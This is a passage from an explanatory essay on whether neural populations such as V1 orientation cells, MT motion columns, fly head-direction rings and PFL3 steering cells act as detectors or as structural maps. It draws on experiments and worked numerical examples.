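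The other explanation is that an orderly map shortens the wiring between cells. Suppose that eight cells with preferred orientations from 0° to 157.5° are in a row, one unit apart, and that each needs a connection to the cell with the next preference, including one from the last back to the first. If the cells are in order of preference, the connections have a total length of 14 units. If the cells for 22.5° and 112.5° swap places, the total rises to 26, although every cell still has the same connections. Around a pinwheel, where the last cell is next to the first, the total is only 8 units. A brain that shortened its wiring in this way would have an orderly map even if no later process were sensitive to distance on the cortical sheet.

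### The reply from local connections

Hubel and Wiesel suggested a use for columns in 1962. In their terms, a simple cell responds to an edge at one exact place, and a complex cell responds to an edge of the same orientation anywhere within a larger region. They proposed that a complex cell gets its input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions. Because a column already groups these cells together, connecting them would take simpler wiring than if they were scattered.

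A cell's position in the orientation map affects which other cells it is likely to connect with, and so may affect what it does. Schummers, Mariño and Sur (2002) tested this by recording from inside cells at different places in the cat's map. Near the centre of a pinwheel, where a cell's neighbours between them prefer all orientations, cells received input for every orientation. In the middle of a column, the input was more selective. But the cells' spikes were about equally selective in both places, so the cells near pinwheel centres somehow compensated for their less selective input.

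Mouse V1 lacks orientation columns, but its neurons still connect preferentially to others with similar tuning. Ko and colleagues (2011) measured the responses of neurons in mouse V1, then tested which of them were connected in slices of the same tissue. Cells with the same preferred orientation were connected twice as often as cells with preferences at right angles. Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a cubic-millimetre reconstruction of mouse visual cortex. Within and between layers and areas, cells with similar responses were connected more often than the closeness of their fibres would explain.

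So the reply explains why the layout might be useful, but it makes the important relation between cells their connections rather than the distance between them. Cats and mice can share the rule "connect to cells with similar preferences", even though only cats have such cells next to one another.

Oldenburg and colleagues (2024) used light to activate groups of neurons in mouse V1 and found that the effect on other cells depended on distance as well as tuning. Activating a group with the same tuning excited similarly tuned cells within about 30 µm but suppressed cells further away. A compact group suppressed cells with different tuning, whereas a spread-out group excited them. Their model attributes these effects to very local excitatory connections and to shared inhibitory cells, which implies that distance predicts the effects because it predicts the connections.

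### Electrodes in motion columns

Cells in MT, an area further along the visual pathway, prefer particular directions of motion, and neighbouring cells tend to share a preference. The layout is less regular than the word "column" suggests. According to Haueis and Margulies, preferred direction doesn't change in discrete steps, and cells selective for depth lie in patches over the direction map. The clustering has still been very useful to experimenters, because a single electrode can excite many cells that prefer about the same direction.

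Salzman and colleagues (1992) showed monkeys a field of dots in which most moved at random and a few moved together. The monkeys reported whether these few dots moved in the direction preferred by the cells near a stimulating electrode or in the opposite direction. On half of the trials, chosen at random, a weak current from the electrode excited the cells. The current significantly affected the monkeys' choices in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of these it led them to choose the cells' preferred direction more often.

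This is good evidence that MT activity helps cause the judgement, which recordings alone could not show. It doesn't tell us how signals from different columns combine, because the monkeys had only two answers to choose from and the stimulation biased them towards one. We would expect the same result if each direction had a separate detector.

Salzman and Newsome (1994) therefore let monkeys choose among eight directions. The dots moved in one direction while the current excited cells that preferred another, much like activating two of the eight cells in the worked example. The monkeys tended to choose the direction of one signal or the other, which suggests a winner-take-all readout. If the brain averaged the two signals, they should often have chosen a direction in between.

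Eye movements gave a different answer. When monkeys follow a moving target with their eyes, they need an estimate of its speed and direction. Groh, Born and Newsome (1997) stimulated MT during this task and examined both the smooth following movements and the quick jumps that catch up with the target. They classified the results of 122 experiments:

| Effect of the current | Smooth following | Quick jumps |
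|---|---|---|
| Averaged with the seen motion | 55 | 70 |
| Added to the seen motion | 6 | 2 |
| Apparent impairment | 47 | 41 |
| No effect | 14 | 9 |

Averaging was the most common result, but it was far from universal.

Nichols and Newsome (2002) then let monkeys report any direction on a continuous scale instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. When the cells at the electrode and the dots favoured different but not nearly opposite directions, the reports often fell in between, as they would if the brain averaged the two signals. When the directions were nearly opposite, the reports tended to follow only one of the signals. The current affected the reports even with the strongest motion stimuli available, and also when the monkeys answered with a hand instead of their eyes.

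These results don't require two readouts, one for similar directions and another for opposite ones, because a simple sum of arrows gives a rather similar pattern. In a simple example, the dots contribute an arrow of length 1 pointing to 0°, and the electrode contributes one of length 0.5 pointing in the direction its cells prefer. If the cells prefer 90°, the sum points to 27°, between the two. If they prefer 170°, it points to 10°, close to the direction of the dots. With the same 170° preference, on a trial where the electrode's arrow has length 1 and the dots' arrow 0.5, the sum points to 160°. An animal that only adds arrows would therefore give answers close to one direction or the other when the two are nearly opposite. A separate process of competition may still exist.

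The monkeys' earlier preference for one of eight answers is harder to explain in this way, since an intermediate direction was often available. The range of answers an animal is trained to give may affect how it uses MT. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) also found signs that the use of MT is flexible. In two of their three monkeys, current at sites without depth tuning strongly biased judgements of direction, while current at depth-tuned sites had little or no effect, although depth was irrelevant to the task. The cells' tuning for direction didn't explain the difference. We therefore can't infer from a column's preferred direction alone how much it influences a given judgement.

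The averaging result is the strongest evidence in the dispute between detectors and maps. It rules out the view that each MT column triggers its own response and the most active column always determines the response. But under Shea's conditions, a population read by averaging is organised without being a structural representation. A better test would be to have monkeys report the angle between two motions and check whether electrical stimulation changes that report as expected if the brain compares activity between columns.

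### Chosen cells in mice

In mouse V1, an electrode would excite cells with every preferred orientation, so Marshel and colleagues (2019) made neurons there sensitive to light and used holograms to aim light at chosen cells. They trained mice to distinguish gratings of two orientations and recorded which cells preferred each orientation. When they then activated a group of cells that preferred one of the orientations, the mice responded as if they had seen the matching grating.

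Above a critical number of activated cells, activity also spread to many other cells with related tuning. This spread occurred without training on the task, but training strengthened it. Smaller groups in layer 5 were as effective as larger groups in layers 2 and 3. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019) chose neurons that tended to set off a whole group, and found that activating just two of them improved performance when the visual stimulus was weak.

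Mouse visual cortex has no orderly layout of preferred orientations, so these experiments separate tuning from layout more cleanly than the work on MT. They also show that cells with related tuning influence one another. But the mice only had to choose between two learned responses. Two groups of cells, each linked to one response, would be enough for that task, and the spread of activity might only strengthen each group's signal. To test whether intermediate orientations matter, an experimenter would have to activate the groups for 0° and 45° together in mice that can report any orientation. A report of about 22.5° would show averaging.

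Similarly tuned neurons can also suppress one another. When Chettih and Harvey (2019) activated single neurons in mouse V1, this suppressed cells with similar tuning more, on average, than cells with different tuning. So similar cells may compete when one is active and reinforce one another when a larger group is active. In both cases the effect depends on how similar the two cells' preferences are, which makes it a candidate for an exploited relation.

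### When neighbours sharpen the tuning

In Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, a simple cell is tuned because its inputs from the thalamus have receptive fields arranged in a line. Other cortical cells needn't contribute. In the mid-1990s, Ben-Yishai, Bar-Or and Sompolinsky, among others, developed recurrent models in which cortical cells with similar preferences excite one another and cells with different preferences inhibit one another, so a weakly tuned input can produce strongly tuned responses.

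The eight cells can show how this works. Suppose their inputs are only weakly tuned,

$$h_i = 10 + 2\cos 2(\theta-\phi_i),$$

so they range from 8 to 12 spikes per second. Each cell also receives activity from the others, weighted by the difference in preferred orientation:

$$r_i = h_i + \sum_j 0.2\cos 2(\phi_i-\phi_j)\,r_j$$

Each cell excites cells with similar preferred orientations, has no effect on those whose preferences differ by 45° and inhibits those whose preferences differ by 90°. When activity settles, the tuned part of the response is five times the tuned part of the input. The rates range from 0 to 20 spikes per second, and for an edge at 30° they equal those in the earlier example. With strong enough weights, the network can form a peak of activity even when the input has no preferred orientation, as in the attractor rings proposed for head direction.

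Exchanging the inputs and outgoing labels of the cells for 22.5° and 112.5°, while leaving the connections between cells unchanged, moves the population vector from 30° to about 49° and shortens it to about a third of its length. This happens because the cells' connections no longer match the similarities between the orientations they respond to. The error occurs even while the edge is plainly visible, when the same exchange did no harm in a population without such connections.

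The size of the effect depends on how much the connections contribute to the tuning. Suppose the input is already well tuned, ranging from 2 to 18 spikes per second, and the weights are only a quarter as strong. The intact network produces the same final rates as before, but the exchange moves the estimate by only about 2°. So two networks with identical tuning curves can depend to very different degrees on the relation between their cells.

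Evidence from real cortex favours the view that cells get their orientation tuning from well-tuned input. Ferster, Chung and Wheat (1996) cooled the cortex of cats to silence most of its cells and found that the remaining input to simple cells was tuned almost as sharply as before. Lien and Scanziani (2013) silenced the cortex of mice with light and found that the thalamus supplied about a third of the excitation in the middle layer, with orientation tuning similar to that of the total excitation. Cortical connections seem mainly to amplify a signal that is already tuned, though amplification by similarly tuned cells could still help with noisy stimuli.

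The strength of the connections between orientation-tuned cells is plausibly an exploited relation in Shea's sense, though its role in ordinary vision is so far uncertain. Connection strength exists independently of the readout, its effects are systematic, and its match with similarity in orientation may help explain why the animal judges edges correctly. One could object that the connections only help to produce each cell's response, as the fibres from the thalamus do, and that later stages then read a set of detectors. Shea's conditions do require later processing to be sensitive to the relation, but in a recurrent network, producing the pattern of activity and processing it are not clearly separate stages. The case would be stronger if experiments showed that the same connections also served a task that compares orientations.

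### The tilt illusion

A vertical grating surrounded by a grating tilted about 15° looks tilted the other way by a degree or two. When the surround is tilted by about 75°, the vertical grating usually looks tilted slightly towards it. In 1970, Blakemore, Carpenter and Georgeson attributed the repulsion between nearby orientations to inhibition between orientation detectors, and many later explanations have the same basic form.

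The eight cells reproduce the repulsion. Suppose an edge at 90° is surrounded by edges at 67.5°. If the surrounding edges lower the response of the 67.5° cell by a fifth and change nothing else, the population vector gives 91.8° instead of 90°. This error has the right direction and about the right size. It arises because the readout doesn't correct the cell's reduced rate for the effect of the surroundings.

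This explanation requires little interaction between orientations. A cell only has to respond less when the surroundings contain its preferred orientation. Other cells with the same preference and receptive fields further out can suppress it, and no cell has to respond to the difference between 67.5° and 90°. The explanation also doesn't require an orderly arrangement of orientation preferences across the cortex, because grey squirrels lack one and the surroundings of some of their V1 cells still have orientation-selective effects.

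This rule doesn't explain the attraction at large angles. With surrounding edges at 22.5°, the same suppression moves the estimate to 90.3°, which is still slightly away from them. Something else must produce the attraction, perhaps a later stage that estimates the tilt of the whole display. The illusion is good evidence that orientation signals affect one another, but it gives little reason to think that the brain represents relations between orientations, because averaging the responses of cells that suppress others with similar preferred orientations would produce most of it.

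### Cells that indicate and images that represent

The philosophers Robert Cummins and Martin Roth argue that an edge-tuned cell is only an indicator, and that the image the visual system builds from such cells' signals represents the scene. Roth explained their view in comments on the blog post *A Lesson from a Vision Scientist*.

Roth starts from the work of Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who looked for a small set of building blocks from which natural images could be composed efficiently. The best set contained about a hundred small oriented edges, much like the preferred stimuli of V1 cells. Roth infers that the cells' function is to supply components for an image. Several images are compatible with the cells' signals, so the system also needs information about which images are likely. Roth suggests that recurrent connections supply this information from neighbouring parts of the developing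 image.

On this view, the finished image represents through its geometry, as a map or scale model does. Its content isn't made up of the contents of the cells' signals, just as the content of a computer picture isn't made up of facts about pixel values. Because the image represents through its geometry, the system can rotate it, enlarge it or work out how a face will look when it is older, and so learn about the thing it depicts. Roth thinks this would not be possible with a set of signals whose contents depended only on what they indicate.

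The neuroscientist Eric Thomson disputed this last step in the same discussion. On an account like Dretske's, a neural state gets its content during an initial period of contact with the world, and the brain can then activate and transform that state when nothing is in view. Thomson also doubted that geometry fixes what a map is about, since a map of Chicago would fit an identical city elsewhere just as well. Roth answered by separating a representation's content from its target. A system may aim to map Chicago but produce a map that fits Madison. To call it a bad map of Chicago, we need to know what layout it shows, apart from what it was meant to show.

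That distinction is helpful, but the claim about V1 now requires evidence that the brain builds an image from edge signals and then uses spatial relations within it. Shin and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the first part. They showed mice illusory bars, which people see where separate shapes suggest an edge. Some V1 cells responded to the illusory bar but not to the shapes alone, and activating those cells with light recreated the bar's activity pattern with no stimulus present. So V1 activity can complete a figure that the eye hasn't received. The experiment doesn't test whether later processes rotate, compare or measure such a figure.

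Even if Cummins and Roth are right, the relations that matter would be those between places in the image. A cell that prefers 45° would contribute a piece of edge at 45°, and the composition wouldn't depend on whether its preference lies between those of two other cells. Their view therefore doesn't support the idea that the brain uses the order of preferred orientations as a map.

### Verdict for each relation

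Each case should be judged separately, because the brain can use one relation among a group of cells and ignore another.

| Relation | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Distance between cells on the cortical sheet | Probably not used. It helps determine which cells connect, but tuned cells work without an orderly layout in rodents. |
| Order of preferred directions in MT | Activity from different columns often combines in a graded way, so MT is an organised population. No experiment described here shows that the brain compares columns. |
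| Connections between cells with similar preferred orientations | The best candidate for an exploited relation. They clearly affect activity, but they may only amplify signals that are already tuned. |
| Suppression by edges in the surroundings | Used in shaping each cell's response. Most of the tilt illusion follows without a representation of the difference between two orientations. |
| Spatial relations between edges in a constructed image | Would make the image a structural representation if later stages used them. The evidence for such use in V1 is still missing. |

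## Head-direction cells and the ring in the fly brain

Researchers have found a circuit in the fruit fly's brain that compares the direction the fly is facing with the direction it is trying to keep, and turns the fly according to the difference. The cells that signal the fly's heading are the counterpart of head-direction cells in rats. Experiments on visual cortex have not yet revealed a similar process that compares one orientation signal with another.

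James Ranck discovered head-direction cells in the 1980s, and Taube, Muller and Ranck published the first quantitative measurements in 1990. They recorded from the postsubiculum, a region near the hippocampus. *Allocentric directional processing in the rodent and human retrosplenial cortex* notes that a cell's firing depends on where the head points, regardless of the body's direction. A typical cell fires over a range of roughly 90°. Researchers have since found similar cells in several connected brain regions of the rat and, according to *Integration of vestibular and visual cues for navigation, visual processing and perception*, in fish, birds, bats, primates and insects.

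The argument that head-direction cells are more than detectors rests on how they keep and change their activity. Considered alone, a cell that fires whenever the head points south-west looks like a detector for that direction.

### How a ring of cells can hold one bump

Theorists proposed a mechanism for head-direction cells, the ring attractor, long before anyone had good evidence of one in a brain. In the model, the cells lie on a circle in order of preferred direction. Each cell excites its near neighbours, so a group of cells can stay active after the input that started it stops. Active cells also inhibit the whole ring, usually through other cells. This stops the active group from spreading and suppresses any other group, which leaves a single bump of activity. If the connections are the same all the way round, the bump can rest anywhere. The circle describes the connections, so the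 cells may be scattered through the tissue.

The bump has to move to follow a turning head. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) describes the usual proposal, which adds two sets of shifter cells. Each shifter cell receives input from the ring cell at its own position and excites a ring cell a little further round, clockwise in one set and anticlockwise in the other. When the head turns, one set becomes more active than the other and excites the cells just ahead of the bump, while inhibition quietens the cells behind it, so the bump moves. When the head stops, the two sets balance and the bump stays in place.

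The position $b$ of the bump then depends on the turning speed $\omega$:

$$b(t) = b(0) + g\int_0^t \omega(s)\,ds$$

The gain $g$ is the number of degrees the bump moves for each degree the animal turns, and it should be 1. With a gain of 0.9, the bump would be 36° short after a full turn. Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues point out in *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit* (2019) that equal turns must also move the bump equally everywhere on the ring. If a quarter turn moved the bump by four of sixteen positions from most places but by only three from "east", an animal that started facing north would face north again after a full turn, but its bump would be one position, or 22.5°, short.

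### The bump in the ellipsoid body

The head-direction ring is unusually easy to see in the fly. Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), fixed a fly's head in place and let the fly walk on a floating ball inside a curved screen. The fly's turns on the ball rotated the picture on the screen, as a real scene would appear to rotate. A microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when neurons are active, from cells now usually called E-PG or compass neurons. Their branches fill the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, and each cell's branches occupy one wedge of it.

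With one bright stripe on the screen, a single bump of activity about 82° wide travelled round the ring as the fly turned. A more complicated scene also produced one bump of about the same width, whereas a picture of the scene on the ring would have been wider and more complex. When the experimenters suddenly moved the stripe, the bump moved to match, sometimes after a delay. In complete darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, though errors built up and very small or slow turns had no effect. If the fly stood still in the dark, activity in the ring sometimes indicated its last heading for more than 30 seconds. When the signal had faded, a bump reappeared in the expected wedges once the fly started walking again.

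These results fit a ring attractor, but they don't show that the compass neurons are part of it, because those neurons could be displaying the state of some other circuit. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* by creating a bump artificially. They made the compass neurons sensitive to light and stimulated one part of the ring while a tethered fly was flying. As the new bump grew, the old one shrank and disappeared. After the light went off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. When they lit two places at once, a strong enough light at one always suppressed the bump at the other.

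The artificial bump drifted gradually through neighbouring wedges, as it would if neighbours excited one another. In a simple winner-take-all circuit, which would also allow only one active place, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. Kim and colleagues also found that making a bump jump 90° took about as much light as making it jump 180°, which favours a model with narrow local excitation and equally strong inhibition everywhere else.

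Another study of the same year, *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, identified shifter cells, a separate population that carries a signal for turning speed and moves the bump in darkness. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* describes how each shifter cell gets input from compass neurons and connects back to their neighbours on one side or the other. But when Kim and colleagues' flies flew in the dark, their bumps persisted but seldom followed their turns. Kim and colleagues suspect that tethering had deprived the flies of the usual signals from their halteres, small organs behind the wings that sense rotation. The ring can therefore hold a heading without updating it, so the two abilities need separate evidence.

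Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the locust's circuit and found that it could also work as a ring attractor, although its wiring differs from the fly's. In the models, the fly's inhibition lets the bump respond faster, and extra connections make the locust's ring less sensitive to noise.

### Sleeping rodents

In 2024, nobody could yet trace the connections between head-direction cells in mammals. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, a study that reviewed the evidence that year, lists persistent firing without input and updating in the dark among the signs of a ring. Sleep provides a further test, because a sleeping animal keeps its head still and its eyes shut. If each cell fired only because its own direction was in view, the population should lose its order during sleep.

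Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*, recorded head-direction cells in the thalamus and postsubiculum of mice, both awake and asleep. During sleep, cells with similar preferred directions continued to fire together, and cells with opposite preferences continued to fire at different times. The bump of activity drifted as though the animal were turning its head. It drifted about as fast in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep as during waking, and about ten times faster in slow-wave sleep.

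Chaudhuri and colleagues looked for the shape that a population's activity forms in activity space, without using the mouse's head direction. They found a ring, and position on it corresponded to head direction. The same ring appeared in REM sleep. When activity strayed from the ring, it quickly returned, as attractor theory requires. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* used another method and also found a ring in recordings from the same brain regions, in both waking and REM sleep.

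A loop in the activity proves little on its own, as the orientation-tuned cells showed, because a stimulus that varies around a circle can produce one. During sleep there is no such stimulus, so the loop must come from the circuit itself or from another region that sends it input.

In a 2022 abstract on World Wide, a site for scientific talks, researchers compared head-direction cells in the thalamus with those in the lateral mammillary nucleus, which sends signals to the thalamus. In REM sleep, both groups kept their waking coordination. In non-REM sleep, the mammillary cells largely lost theirs and often fired together whatever their preferred directions, while the thalamic cells stayed as well coordinated as before. So the thalamic cells can't simply have copied their coordination from the mammillary cells during non-REM sleep. The loop of connections between thalamus and cortex is a likely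 source, but a conference abstract is weak evidence for ruling out others.

### Recalibrated detectors?

A rat's head-direction cells can change their preferred directions when the rat enters a different room, so they aren't tuned to magnetic north or any other fixed direction. The preferred directions rotate together. If one rotates by 70°, so do the others, and two that were 40° apart remain 40° apart.

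The fly's compass has the same freedom. Seelig and Jayaraman found that in one fly the bump might lie at the top of the ring when the stripe was straight ahead, and in another fly at the bottom. The offset sometimes changed between trials in a single fly. Writing $\theta$ for the heading and $c$ for the offset,

$$b = \theta + c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_1 - b_2 = \theta_1 - \theta_2$$

for any two headings while $c$ stays the same. The difference between two bump positions corresponds to the same turn in every fly. The position of one bump corresponds to no particular heading until something sets $c$.

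This is the main argument against treating the cells as a set of detectors. A detector must correspond reliably to a particular condition, and no wedge of the ellipsoid body does so permanently. A map would need stable relations between the wedges, which the ellipsoid body does have.

Someone who favours detectors can reply that landmarks recalibrate the cells. On this view, each cell detects a direction relative to whatever landmark is most useful at the time. The cells rotate together because they all follow the same landmark, so no relation between them is needed. Some of the standard evidence does not rule this out. *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers* reports recordings of 30 head-direction cells from five rats. When the experimenters rotated a card on the wall by 90°, the cells' preferred directions usually rotated by about 90° too, as they would if each cell were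 a separate detector tied to the card.

The reply is harder to defend when the cells have no single landmark to follow. Seelig and Jayaraman showed flies two identical stripes placed so that they corresponded to opposite sides of the ring. If each wedge detected a stripe at its own angle, two wedges should have been active. Instead there was one bump, which usually locked to one stripe and in a few cases switched to the other. The reply is harder still to defend for sleep and darkness, when activity stays coordinated although nothing in view could be calibrating the cells. And when Kim and colleagues used light to create a new bump, the old one disappeared and the new one persisted, even though the light carried no information about the surroundings.

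The reply is partly right, since landmarks do set the offset, and without them the compass can lose its alignment with the world. Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022), in *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, rotated rats under conditions that disorient them. The cells kept firing, but not for any particular direction. If the rats could see landmarks, the preferred directions stayed stable. Landmark signals therefore matter even if the ring is a map, because a map of directions that is never anchored would be useless for finding anything. These signals act much like the receiver in a navigation device, which places a dot on the map.

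Dretske's appeal to history doesn't save the reply either. Evolution can't have given one wedge the function of indicating "stripe on the left", because the same wedge in another fly goes with "stripe behind". Learning might have done so, but then the fly would have to relearn sixteen separate functions whenever the offset changed. It is far simpler to give the whole ring one relational function, which is to shift its activity by the right amount when the fly turns.

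### Counting turns

The fly most clearly uses a relation between the cells when it updates its heading in darkness. The shifter cells pass activity to the neighbouring wedge on one side, whatever heading the bump corresponds to, and the fly's estimate stays correct because neighbouring wedges correspond to neighbouring headings. This satisfies most of Shea's conditions. A fly standing still in the dark also meets the criterion of control from within, since its surroundings no longer determine where the bump lies. None of these experiments exchanged the inputs and outputs of two wedges while leaving the connections round the ring unchanged, which would be the decisive test in the eight-cell example. The closest result to that test is the slow drift of an artificial bump through neighbouring wedges.

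When landmarks repeatedly show an animal that it has moved more or less than its own movements suggest, the gain $g$ soon changes to match. In the preprint *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics*, Jayakumar, Sueoka and colleagues (2025) recorded head-direction cells and place cells at the same time. Their gains changed in step, although landmarks controlled the two kinds of cell differently. So landmarks can correct both the bump's current position and the rule by which it moves, and a theory of separate detectors includes no such rule.

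Animals that climb need a more complicated rule. Suppose a rat is on top of a large box, facing south. It walks over the edge and down the south wall, turns left, walks round the corner onto the east wall, turns left again and climbs back onto the top. It has made two left turns of 90°, so a compass that counted only those turns would now indicate north, but the rat is facing west. *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space* describes a similar error for an animal carried around a sphere. The compass can avoid the error by also counting the quarter turn that the rat made about the vertical when it rounded the corner. Williams, Street and colleagues (2026) report in *Head direction cells use a head-referenced dual-axis updating rule in 3D space* that head-direction cells do follow a rule with two axes of rotation. The geometry of the world, and not any single stimulus, determines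 how activity has to move round the ring in this case.

Head-direction cells don't always signal where the head is pointing, either. In a 2025 study, *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, the internal direction signal of rodents swung alternately left and right several times a second, even in darkness, in unfamiliar places and in REM sleep. The swings are so regular that they look more like a process that uses the ring to sample directions near the current one than like errors of detection.

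The philosopher Oron Shagrir had used a simpler system of this kind to answer Ramsey, who held that structural representations belong to classical theories of cognition and not to newer ones based on neural networks. Shagrir's *Structural representations and the brain* (2012) bases the reply on models of how the brain holds the eyes still. A brief velocity signal makes the eyes jump to a new point, but the muscles need a steady position signal to keep them there. A network in the hindbrain converts the first signal into the second. If the eyes move at 200° per second for 50 milliseconds, the network's firing should settle at the level for an eye position 10° further over. *Neuronal basis of horizontal eye velocity-to-position integration* describes such firing, which is sustained and proportional to eye position.

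The levels of firing in this network are ordered like eye positions, and the velocity signal that moves the eye also moves the network from one level to another. Shagrir concluded that structural representation has a central role in such models. He is right that these levels aren't detector states, because the input that sets them signals velocity, not eye position. The case is weaker than the fly's compass because the muscles respond to one level at a time, and the activity helps to cause the eye position it corresponds to, so a sceptic can call it a motor command. It has also been unclear whether the network's connections hold the level or each neuron holds its own. If each neuron holds its own, the only relations in use are those between the levels of a single cell, and the population adds nothing. For the fly's ring, Kim and colleagues ruled out a purely cellular explanation.

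### Adding arrows for the direction of travel

A fly doesn't always move in the direction it faces. It may walk sideways, or a gust may blow it off course. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022) found cells in the fan-shaped body, a structure next to the ellipsoid body, whose bump follows the direction of travel rather than the heading. These cells receive input from four other populations, each carrying a copy of the heading bump shifted by a fixed angle, roughly 45° or 135° to one side or the other. Each copy gets taller as the fly moves faster along the matching diagonal of its body.

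Each copy is a wave of activity across the columns of the fan-shaped body. It can be read as an arrow, with the position of the peak giving the angle and the height of the wave giving the length. Adding the waves column by column adds the arrows. Suppose a fly faces 30° (measured clockwise from north) and slides directly to its right. The arrows for its front-right and back-right diagonals point to 75° and 165° and are equally long, while the other two are negligible. The sum points to 120°, the direction of travel.

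The vector sum by itself is no better evidence of a map than a population vector is. The displacement of the copies matters more, because moving a bump a fixed number of columns corresponds to a fixed angle from the heading, wherever the bump is. A strict reader of Shea could answer that the displacement is only a bundle of wires, each linking one labelled cell to another. On that reading, the vector sum does not help settle whether the cells are detectors or a map.

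### Comparing heading with goal

Steering is a better test, because a fly that drifts off course must work out how its heading differs from its goal. Two 2024 *Nature* papers describe the circuit that does this.

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, studied flies walking in a straight line at an arbitrary angle to a bright bar, which flies will do for hundreds of body lengths. When the researchers rotated the scene by 90°, the bump in the compass neurons moved by about 90°. A second bump, in the FC2 cells of the fan-shaped body, stayed where it was on average, and the flies turned back towards their old course. So the FC2 bump behaves like a signal for the goal.

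To find out whether the FC2 bump also sets the course, the researchers used light to place it at two positions about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The flies switched between two headings that differed by 166° on average, close to the 180° expected from the anatomy. The heading for a given position differed from fly to fly, so stimulating that position did not produce a fixed behaviour such as walking towards the bar. The distance between two positions, however, corresponded to about the same change in heading in every fly.

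Both bumps feed a set of 24 cells called PFL3. Half of them promote left turns and half promote right turns. In each of twelve columns, a left cell and a right cell get the same goal signal, but their heading signals come from different places, so that they prefer headings on either side of that column's goal. A simplified version of the model shows what this achieves. Let a column prefer the goal $\phi$, let the fly's heading be $H$ and its goal $G$, and measure all angles clockwise. Each cell adds its two inputs and squares the result:

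$$r_{\text{right}} = \bigl[\cos(H-\phi+67.5^\circ)+\cos(G-\phi)\bigr]^2$$

$$r_{\text{left}} = \bigl[\cos(H-\phi-67.5^\circ)+\cos(G-\phi)\bigr]^2$$

The squaring stands in for the measured curve that relates a cell's voltage to its firing, and the equal weights are invented. The angle of 67.5° comes from the model in Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*. Adding up the twelve columns gives:

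| The fly faces | All right cells | All left cells | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| its goal | 16.6 | 16.6 | none |
| 30° to the right of its goal | 10.4 | 21.5 | left |
| 90° to the right of its goal | 0.9 | 23.1 | left, twice as strongly |
| directly away from its goal | 7.4 | 7.4 | none |

The totals depend only on the difference between $H$ and $G$, so a fly heading 70° with a goal of 40° makes the same turn as one heading 230° with a goal of 200°. If the cells added their inputs without squaring, each side's total would be zero for every heading and goal, so a readout that only adds can't determine the turn.

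This meets the requirement that bee dances and eye-angle signals failed. The displacement between two bumps corresponds to the angle between two directions, and the fly turns according to that angle. The bumps are in different structures, but they share a frame whether or not PFL3 cells compare them, because the fan-shaped body takes its directions from the compass neurons. This matters because Shea excludes relations that consist in a readout's own reactions, so the displacement would not count if it existed only because PFL3 cells line the structures up.

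We can still describe each PFL3 cell as a detector for a particular heading combined with a particular goal. That description is accurate, but it omits why the cells' outputs can be added. Every left cell has nearly the same angle between its preferred heading and its preferred goal, and every right cell has the mirror image of that angle. In the full model of Mussells Pires and colleagues, this symmetry makes the fly settle on its goal with a spread of only 0.06° across all goals. If the cells had unrelated pairs of preferences, each would still be a good detector, but the fly would go off course.

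In the last row of the table, a fly facing exactly the wrong way gets no turning signal. This is a weakness of the model, since real flies turn quickly from that position. Westeinde and colleagues attribute the quick turn to a related set of cells, PFL2, whose heading signal is displaced by 180° and which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Activating these cells made the flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction, and slow down or walk backwards. Once the fly has turned slightly either way, the left and right cells can steer it.

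### Silencing the circuit

Mussells Pires and colleagues also used a memory task to test what a fly loses without these cells. Flies like to walk upwind, so the researchers blew air on the fly for 30 seconds from a fixed direction in its virtual world. Then the air stopped, the scene jumped by 180°, and they recorded whether the fly returned to the direction it had been following. They tried six wind directions.

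Flies with silenced compass neurons still walked upwind while the air was on. This needs no compass, because a fly can turn towards the side where it feels the wind. Once the air stopped, they failed to keep to the remembered direction. Silencing PFL3 cells had a milder effect. The available genetic tools reached only about 10 of the 24 cells, and the silenced flies held 0.55 to 1.33 fewer of the six directions than controls. The model predicted a loss of about that size with 7 to 17 cells missing. One of the two main runs of the experiment was only borderline significant, and some other ways of silencing the cells gave weaker trends.

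Stimulation experiments support the same conclusion. Activating PFL3 cells on one side of the brain made flies turn to that side on 92% of trials, while activating PFL1 cells, which look similar, did not have this effect.

Silencing compass neurons shows that the fly needs them to hold a course from memory, but silencing would also disable a bank of detectors, so it can't distinguish detectors from a map. To test whether the fly uses the relation between its heading and its goal, an experimenter could work in darkness and use light to move the heading bump and the goal bump by the same distance in the same direction. The fly should keep walking straight if it steers by the displacement between the bumps, and turn if each position of the goal bump has its own fixed effect on where the fly goes. Experimenters have so far moved each bump separately.

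## Grid cells and their modules

A single ring of cells can represent heading because an animal that keeps turning one way returns to its original heading. Walking in one direction keeps taking the animal to new places, which its brain has to represent with a limited number of cells. Rats and mice seem to do this with grid cells, each of which fires at places that form a repeating triangular lattice.

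Hafting and colleagues (2005) discovered grid cells in the rat medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. The places where a grid cell fires form a lattice. The spacing of the lattice is the distance between neighbouring firing places, its orientation is the angle of its rows relative to the room, and its phase is its position, which changes if the lattice slides without turning or stretching. Cells close together in the tissue had similar spacings and orientations but different phases.

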